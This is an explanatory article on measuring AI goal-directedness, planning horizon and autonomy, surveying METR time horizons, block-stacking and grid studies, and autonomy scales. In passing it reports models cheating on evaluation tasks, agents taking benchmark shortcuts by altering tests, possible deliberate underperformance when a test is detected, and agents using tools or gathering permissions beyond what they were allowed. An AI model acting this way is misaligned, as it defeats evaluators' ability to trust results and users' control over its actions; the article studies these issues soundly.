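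The hard part is estimating how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. For the tower of two blocks, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that makes the same errors while choosing blocks. Suppose the blocks are really 9, 8 and 7.5 cm tall, and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.4 and +0.3. The estimates are 8.8, 7.6 and 7.8, so the simulated model stacks the first and third blocks and gets 16.5 cm instead of the possible 17. The average height over 10,000 such simulations is the height to expect if the model fully used its abilities.

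The evaluation covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, and Gemini 1.5 Pro also came close to full goal-directedness. Even the top two seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, though the small gap might have been due to chance. Several models got full scores on cognitive effort.

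Most models lost points because they stopped measuring too soon. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Averaging nine measurements of a 9 cm block, instead of relying on one, cuts the typical error from 0.9 cm to 0.3 cm.

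GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when they had nothing else to do, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan, which lowered their goal-directedness scores. On the same task, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high scores despite making mistakes, because they made them about as often as expected from their abilities. This is good evidence that the measure captures something other than performance.

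The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues compared this ranking with results from a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through and the model can rebuild it or give up. The order was similar except for the Gemini models. This is encouraging for anyone who wants one score per model, but all of these tests involve stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues would like to see hundreds of tasks across dozens of fields.

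Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities predicted, so this kind of prompt only partly fixes low effort.

The method depends on the model trying hard in the separate ability tests. If a model could build an 18 cm tower but makes equally little effort in the tests and the task, its predicted and actual heights may both be 17 cm, giving it a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues argue that short tasks need less persistence than long ones, and the drop in measurements supports this. Their argument is weaker for a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it detects a test.

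A low score can also have causes other than weak goal-directedness. A model might not understand how the steps fit together, although this seems to have been rare, judging from the logs. Long conversations can also make models less accurate, but Everitt and colleagues found that this didn't explain the drop.

The tests ran in March and April 2025 and left out models that reason at length before answering, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Newer models have since replaced all eight tested models, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

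### Distractions and internal maps

A newer study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested a model that does reason before it acts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B saw each grid in full as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time. The researchers counted how many of its moves lay on a shortest route.

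The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating a grid, mirroring it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. When the swap moved the goal to the top left, the model changed its route to match. This is especially useful evidence because a program that had only learned to move towards the bottom right would have failed.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, and the model picked it up 67% of the time. Its success rate was 71% with the key and 76% without it, but with 100 runs of each version, that gap could easily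 be chance.

In the grid with the key and no door, 97% of the model's moves were still correct, so a measure that considered only the goal square would barely detect the model's attraction to the key. The key seems to have attracted the model because keys are usually useful. An agent in an office might similarly collect passwords or permissions its task doesn't require, and an evaluator who scored only the finished task wouldn't notice.

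They also trained small programs, called probes, to detect from the model's internal activity where it represented itself and the goal, and which moves it planned. The probes recovered a rough map, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. The model's activity contained more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned, and more about the next move afterwards.

Knowing where a model's internal map places the goal helps to distinguish a mistaken system from one that isn't pursuing the goal. If the goal is on the right but the map places it on the left, a step to the left is a sensible attempt to reach it. Everitt and colleagues separate ability from effort by testing abilities beforehand, while probes might separate them for a single move. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so finding a map that matches the behaviour is weaker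 evidence than changing the map and seeing the behaviour change with it.

### Empowerment

In April 2026, *Active Inference* proposed measuring agency by empowerment, which is how much control a system has over what it will observe next. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which a system acts to get the observations it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Empowerment is:

empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; O)

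A is the action, O is the next observation, and I is the number of bits of information the observation gives about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the system could choose its actions. If three actions lead to three different observations, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and if they all lead to the same observation, it is 0.

The example is a simulated maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that points to the cheese. Going left or right traps it there. At the start, left and right each have an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent can't tell their results apart and effectively has two actions, which gives 1 bit. Once trapped, it has 0 bits. After visiting the cue, it knows the result of each of the three actions, so it has 1.585 bits. *Active Inference* calls these intermediate,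 low and high agency, respectively.

These numbers depend more on the agent's position than on the agent itself, since the same program can move from intermediate to low agency in one step. They also don't measure the pursuit of a goal. An agent that always visits the cue and then takes the cheese is as goal-directed as possible in this maze, and MEG would give it the maximum score. But *Active Inference* points out that if empowerment counts only the actions an agent's preferences allow, this agent's empowerment is always 0, because its preferences allow only one action at each step. Similarly, a footballer in front of an open goal could kick the ball anywhere, but has only one real option if they want to score.

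Empowerment is closer to efficacy, but it doesn't measure how much each change matters. A choice between three wallpapers and a choice between three drug doses both give 1.585 bits. *Active Inference* also suggests that physical barriers work on agents with no empowerment, while highly empowered agents need controls that shape their preferences. One small simulation with beliefs set by hand isn't enough to support this policy. A company would also have trouble applying it, because the required controls would change whenever the agent reached a dead end and its empowerment fell.

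### Does every behaviour fit some goal?

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, as the search for unknown goals has shown. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the problem remains even for sensible goals, because a sensible goal has many versions. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under an hour.

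An evaluator can distinguish between some possible goals by changing the situation. If someone replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs to it, hunger is a better explanation than a love of cheese. No experiment can rule out every alternative, but most decisions don't require that. If a bank learns that its agent moves money without permission, it should restrict the agent whether its goal is to please a customer or to finish early.

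A coding agent that wants to fix a bug behaves the same as one that wants the tests to pass, as long as fixing the bug is the only way to pass them. The difference matters when a shortcut is available, and according to Lassiter and Bent, agents often use shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores. An evaluator could therefore make the test files editable and see whether the agent changes the program or the tests. MacDermott and colleagues also suggest using such changes to tell a system's real goals from ones that happen to fit its behavior. Their measure can't do this on its own, because it scores only the situations that the system encounters.

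Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away from it, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, an evaluator has to consider what each mouse believes about the other, and this calculation quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. A scripted opponent would make the calculation manageable, but the system might behave differently towards a real one.

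### The choice of frame

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly think that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

The measures themselves support this. In another of Orseau and colleagues' tests, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. For the same movements, their measure strongly favours the agent explanation if agents can change goals, but favours the device explanation if each agent has to keep one goal throughout.

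The list of options can also change a score. The system that picks the favoured option 90% of the time gets 0.53 of the 1 bit available. Suppose the evaluator then realises that the system had two other options, both worthless, which it never took. Guessing among four options would be right only 25% of the time, so the score rises to 1.37 out of a possible 2 bits, or from 53% to 69% of the maximum. There is often no correct list. For example, a chatbot that answers a question could have written a practically unlimited number of other replies.

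A measurement that depends on a frame can still be useful. A car's speed depends on what it is measured against, but police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure speed against the road. Goal-directedness has no agreed standard yet, so a profile should state which options, goals and observations the evaluator used, and whether the score changes much under other reasonable choices. If one system scores higher than another under all reasonable choices, their ranking doesn't depend on the frame.

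### Goals from the prompt

In both the block-stacking and grid experiments, the model received its goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues accept that they measured only how far a model pursues the goal it is given. A model that stops measuring blocks early may be pursuing another goal very effectively, such as giving the short answers that its developer rewarded during training.

A system that scores high on an assigned goal is mostly what a customer wants, but it can still be dangerous because it may pursue the goal by means that nobody would approve. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles require people to be only partly goal-directed. For example, a salesperson should try to make money, but not by fraud. An evaluator could test whether an agent observes such limits by giving it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and recording whether it stops.

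Many worries about AI concern goals that nobody assigned, and there is much less evidence about those. An evaluator could in principle use MEG to search for such goals, but MacDermott and colleagues tried this only in a small grid world, and they warn that the calculation may be impractical for larger systems. MEG also requires an evaluator to run many different behaviours in the system's environment, which is easy in a grid world but not in a hospital. A simpler method is to place something tempting but irrelevant near the task and count how often the system goes after it. The useless key is a small example of what an evaluator might find this way.

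For now, a profile can give a score for effort on assigned goals, along with the tasks and prompts used to measure it. It should list any evidence of unassigned goals separately. A blank entry would mean only that nobody has found such a goal, so the evaluator should say how thoroughly they searched.

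## Measuring how far ahead a system plans

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers the effects of its actions, which may be only its next step or many years. People also use the term for the number of steps a system can plan and for the length of task it can finish, but the three can differ greatly. Someone who plants an oak for their grandchildren thinks decades ahead, though the plan has only a few steps. A chess program may work out 20 moves in advance and give no weight to anything after the game. A clerk can spend a month copying a ledger without thinking beyond the next line.

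### Discount factors

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and its developer usually decides how much later rewards count. The developer does this with a discount factor, γ, and the program learns to maximise:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.5 when it is 69 steps away and 0.37 when it is 100 steps away. A program that gets a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total of 1 / (1 − γ), or 100, the same as 100 rewards at full value. Engineers therefore say the program has an effective horizon of about 100 steps. With γ at 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and with γ at 0.999 it is 1,000. Rewards past the horizon still count, and with γ at 0.99 they make up 37% of the total.

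The length of the horizon in time depends on how often the system acts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that adjusts its motors ten times a second looks about ten seconds ahead, while a program that orders stock once a day looks about 100 days ahead.

An evaluator who doesn't know a system's discount factor could estimate it by offering the system 10 points now or 20 points later, and lengthening the delay until it takes the 10. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would switch at a delay of about 69 steps. But a system that doesn't discount would make the same choices if it assigned a 1% chance at every step to the game ending before it received the points. The evaluator therefore has to guarantee the later points and make sure the system treats them as guaranteed.

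The discount factor describes what training rewards, which may differ from how the trained program makes decisions. A young squirrel buries nuts before it has ever seen a winter, and a program could similarly learn a habit that leads to a reward 100 steps later without predicting anything. Language models may have no useful discount factor to report. Developers often give a model one undiscounted reward at the end of a task, so the effective horizon is the length of the task.

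### How METR measures time horizon

The best-known measure in this area is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes or how long agents run unattended in real use. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

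METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the time that testers took.

Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from four to eight. Finally, METR reads off the task length where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

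Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, can serve as an example. On METR's original suite of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = s × log₂(H / L)

p is the chance of success, L is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and s is the slope. When p is 80%, the left side is ln 4, or 1.386. Going from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so s is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third.

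A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives a success rate of about 71%. A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer, which gives about 33%.

METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models (METR, 2026). The 50% horizon rose by 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5. In March, METR corrected an error in its calculations. By October, its data file listed a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 50% horizon is almost the same as on the original suite, but the 80% horizon is nearly twice as long, so the new curve is steeper, with a slope of about 0.54.

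| Task length | Predicted success, original suite | Predicted success, current suite |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 77% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 54% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 29% |

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, so a system may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

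### Current values

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Newer models have much longer horizons. These values come from Metavert, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
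| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of the older GPT-5.2 at a 50% success rate, but its horizon is only four minutes longer at 80%. Someone deciding how much work to give an agent without checking it should probably look at the 80% column.

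The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can find a model's upper limit only with tasks that the model fails. METR's David Rein called the estimate "extremely noisy". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses.

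METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

In June, METR got three different horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust. Suppose, for example, that a model tries a task six times, succeeding honestly three times, succeeding by cheating once and failing twice. Its success rate is 50% if the cheating run counts as a failure, 60% if the evaluator discards it, and 67% if it counts as a success. Counting that run as a success instead of a failure doubles the odds of success, from 1:1 to 2:1. If the odds doubled at every task length, the horizon of a model with the slope from the Claude Opus 4.5 example would more than triple.

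On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Despite these weak results on judgment, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

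### How accurate the horizons are

The human times are a large source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, notes that METR averages only the successful attempts. If slower people tend to give up, the average makes a task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. People also differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as that spread would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

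The doubling time is more reliable and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

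Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's suite consists mostly of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other domains, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Within OpenAI's own research, agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them, according to *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

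OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the middle of these two ranges puts the 50% horizon in October at a little over two hours. This rough figure is far below the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier.

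Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of this gap comes from how long people take to do the tasks. METR's testers are new to each task, while a specialist who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster, so the same work would count as a shorter task. Even a tenfold difference wouldn't explain the whole gap. Naam's calculation also includes his own correction for unclear or impossible tasks.

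### Finishing long tasks without planning

Even a perfectly accurate time horizon would measure planning imperfectly, because a system can finish a long task one step at a time. METR tries to exclude the easiest cases by counting a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, since many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. But this mostly requires an agent to remember what it has tried and respond to what it finds, and the agent may never need to predict a problem.

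A system's horizon can also grow without the system planning further ahead. Suppose a task fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it improves to 99.5%, it can finish 138 steps with the same chance, so its horizon has doubled only because it makes fewer mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

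This simple model doesn't fit the data perfectly. For Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured value is only 27 minutes. The likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, so even some quite short ones are too hard for a model.

Foresight is also less valuable in METR's tasks than in many jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. Very few of the tasks penalize mistakes, few require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other agents. Foresight matters more to someone who has one chance to move a hospital's records to a new system than to a programmer who can test each change instead of predicting whether it will work. An evaluator could measure the effect of being able to reverse mistakes by giving a model the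 same task with and without an undo button and comparing its success rates.

Another objection is that the time people need is a strange measure of a task's difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus calls the premise flawed but praises the care put into the tasks. One task, writing software that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. That work has many details to get right, but a task can also take a long time because people type slowly. A couple can choose a 30-year mortgage in an hour, even though the choice depends on what they expect decades later.

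Like generality, time horizon fails the capability test. A profile should therefore list it under capability and leave the planning score blank unless there is separate evidence that the system looks ahead.

### Planning benchmarks and simulated businesses

An evaluator can get such evidence by making a model produce a whole plan before it can act. In Blocksworld, an old puzzle in AI research, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. The evaluator can set puzzles whose shortest solutions take more and more moves, and record where the model starts to fail. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary problems but only about 24% of larger ones that needed at least 20 moves. When they replaced the familiar words with misleading ones, without changing the logic, it solved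 52.8% of the ordinary problems. The model is now obsolete, but its lower score on the reworded problems shows why a benchmark needs unfamiliar versions, since a model may recognise a puzzle it has seen before.

A reasoning model can plan by trying out moves in writing before it answers, and people can read that writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without this written reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks and did much better than earlier models on puzzles that require several reasoning steps in a row. Because so many scores were high, the usual curve fit badly, and even a rough estimate of its time horizon required adding ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks. The result is relevant to planning, but most of these tasks measure reasoning in general.

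Simulated businesses test planning over a longer period. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in 2025, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for a human player, but its worst run ended with less than $500. Some models assumed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and never recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's memory filling up, so forgetting doesn't fully explain them. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was turning $500 into about $8,000 on a newer version that lasts a simulated year.

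Deliveries take several days, so a good manager orders before the vending machine is empty. But a high profit doesn't prove that the model looks ahead. If the machine sells eight cans a day and delivery takes four days, "order when 32 cans are left" works well without any prediction. To test for planning, an evaluator could announce that the supplier will close for two weeks next month, then check whether the model buys extra stock beforehand. A model that only follows the rule would run out.

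### Looking for plans inside a model

Researchers can also look for planning inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it wrote the first word of the second line. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which shows that it had been using the plan.

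Erik Jenner and colleagues found something similar in 2024 in the network behind Leela, a strong chess program. They ran the network without the search that Leela normally uses to examine future positions. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the network's information about the square for that later move also made it much worse at choosing its current move.

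A probe can find information about a model's later output whether or not the model is planning ahead, because information the model needs for the current word may also happen to help with a later one. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found that this overlap explained most of what they saw in small language models, though deliberate preparation seemed to increase with size.

These experiments show models looking ahead by a few words or moves, which is far short of planning over weeks. An agent on a long job usually writes its plan in a file or in its reasoning, where an evaluator can read it, but it may not follow that plan. To check, the evaluator could change one later step in the file, such as which supplier to use on Friday, and see whether the agent's behaviour that day changes too.

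## Measuring autonomy separately from capability

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that autonomy is separate from capability, so a developer can raise or lower it without changing the model, tools or environment. Similarly, if an employer stops insisting on signing every payment, a skilled accountant does more alone without having become more skilled.

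They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it processes figures in the background all day without supervision. An agent that has many tools but asks for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy.

This definition is about design, so it describes granted autonomy. To measure an agent's exercised autonomy, an evaluator has to observe the agent at work.

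### The user's role at each level

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels by what the user does. Their running example is a request for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, which the same agent handles differently at each level.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises pages and completes code on request | Plans and runs the whole job |
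| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks which topics to explore further | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only for passwords, help when stuck, and approval of important actions | Approves or rejects, and chooses in advance what needs approval |
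| 5 | Observer | Writes the whole report alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

A higher level of autonomy isn't always better. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, though it could make sense inside a closed simulation, or where a confused user would make the result worse.

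The user can also be another AI agent. If a chatbot calls a medical agent, the chatbot is that agent's user. The medical agent could consult the chatbot at every step and get a low score for autonomy, even though no person sees the exchange. An evaluator should therefore record whether the user is human.

### Separate scales for capability and permission

These levels cover only part of the employer's decision. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a second scale for what the system can do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues designed the two scales for internal reviews at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work.

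| Level | Capability | Permitted autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Does one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to give advice | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse them or other safeguards |
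| 4 | Works out an open-ended series of steps from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves each step |
| 5 | Runs, monitors and adapts an entire operation | Acts within a policy without routine human involvement |

A reviewer first rates the system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy the company may permit. The reviewer then considers the possible damage, whether people could reverse it and who would be accountable, and lowers the permitted level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at level 1, the company has to redesign the system.

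ExxonMobil has applied the scales to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. It is at capability level 4 because it can detect a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair after a single request. None of the agents inside it is above level 3, so a reviewer who scored them one at a time would have underestimated the system. The company permits it only level 3 autonomy because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data.

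The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has level 3 capability and level 2 permission, so it can only give advice. Engineers can't easily check its answers against an independent source, and nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. If safeguards improve, ExxonMobil can raise either system's permission without reassessing its capability.

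Limiting a system's permission to its level of capability is sensible advice, but a reckless company could ignore it. If a company let a system with level 2 capability act at level 4, an evaluator who assumed that permission never exceeds capability would miss one of the most worrying combinations. Zheng and colleagues also say that a less capable system may get more freedom if its work is narrow enough, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. A profile should record the permission a system has, whether or not that permission is appropriate.

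### When "autonomy" means capability

Some researchers use the word "autonomy" for something closer to skill. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define it as the hardest level of task that an agent completes often enough:

autonomy = max { k : success rate at complexity k ≥ H }

H is the success rate the user requires, and k is the number of meaningful steps in the task. Several clicks that together change a slide's title font count as one step.

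Suppose an agent succeeds on 94% of two-step tasks, 88% of four-step tasks, 82% of six-step tasks and 61% of eight-step tasks. If the user requires a success rate of 80%, the agent's autonomy is 6. If its owner then requires a person to approve every action, and that person always says yes, the agent can no longer act alone. Its success rates are the same, so its autonomy is still 6.

Wang and colleagues call their measure a "capability boundary". It works much like METR's time horizon but counts steps instead of human working time. They prefer steps because the time a task takes also depends on the skill of the people doing it. The measure can help a user decide how much work to hand over. If an agent is unlikely to write a whole learning algorithm with 80% reliability, the user can give it smaller pieces. But the measure doesn't track how much work the user has handed over, so it belongs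 under capability in a profile.

The formula can also hide failures on easier tasks. An agent that succeeds on 70% of two-step tasks and 85% of six-step tasks still scores 6. This could matter because Wang and colleagues found that agents struggled with finding information and working with others, particularly on simpler tasks. It helps to look at the success rate at every level as well as the final score.

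The test that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose for their levels has a similar problem. An evaluator first runs the agent without help and assigns it level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it fails, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds. Suppose two agents have identical settings, and neither is required to involve a person. The first succeeds alone and gets level 5, while the second needs advice and gets level 3. Their developers granted them equal autonomy, and only their skill differs. An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording the help an agent's design requires separately from the help it needs to succeed.

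### Code, human gates and composite scores

Reading an agent's code is a more direct way to find out how much autonomy it has been granted. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) proposed this method, which scores the code for impact and oversight. For example, a tool that sends emails raises the agent's impact, and a setting that makes the agent ask before sending them raises its oversight. If the developer removes the setting, only the oversight score changes.

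This is cheaper and safer than running the agent, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that it can't capture how the agent and its user interact. A confirmation box looks the same in the code whether the user reads each request or clicks without looking. The code may also reveal little about impact if the agent can type any command into a computer. The agent's impact then depends on what its account is permitted to change, so the reviewer needs to check those permissions too.

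Another method is to count the points where the agent has to wait for a person. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a mandatory human gate as an intervention that the ordinary work can't continue without. Setting limits at the start, watching the agent, checking its work afterwards and having an emergency stop don't count. For example, a system called AutoLabs prepares instructions for laboratory equipment, and the verification step counts as a gate because a person must complete it before the experiment starts.

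Li and colleagues consider only whether a process has any gates. An evaluator could also calculate a rate:

human-gate rate = consequential decisions that need human approval / all consequential decisions

If an agent makes 40 consequential decisions in a job and needs approval for 10, its approval rate is 25%. This rate distinguishes an agent that asks once from one that asks 40 times, but it depends on which decisions count as consequential. If the evaluator adds 60 routine file saves to the list, the rate falls to 10% even though the agent hasn't changed. The evaluator should therefore settle the list before looking at the settings. The rate also doesn't measure monitoring, so an agent with an attentive supervisor can get the same 0% as one that nobody watches.

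Composite scores combine several signs of autonomy. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, use the share of tasks that an agent creates for itself and the share on which it consults someone:

autonomy score = w₁ × (self-created tasks / all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks with consultation / all tasks)

The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that creates 15 of its 20 tasks and consults someone on four of the 20 scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 0.78. The score measures exercised autonomy because it is based on what happened during the work.

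An agent can raise its score just by dividing the same work into more subtasks. Suppose a user assigns one task and the agent never asks for help. The agent scores 0.88 if it creates three subtasks and 0.98 if it creates 19.

Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of a game in which a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer order beer from one another. They prompted an agent to act at one of five levels of autonomy, from leaving every decision to the user to working without any input. The scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, but most were near the top and the average was 0.83. The researchers accept that this clustering suggests their set-up wasn't very sensitive.

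One explanation is that a prompt doesn't enforce permissions, so an agent with a working tool for placing orders may use it even after being told to wait for approval. Another is that agents kept dividing their goals into subtasks, which raises the score regardless of the prompt. The simulated user also approved every request, so asking for approval lowered an agent's score without giving anyone real control.

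### One coding agent in two deployments

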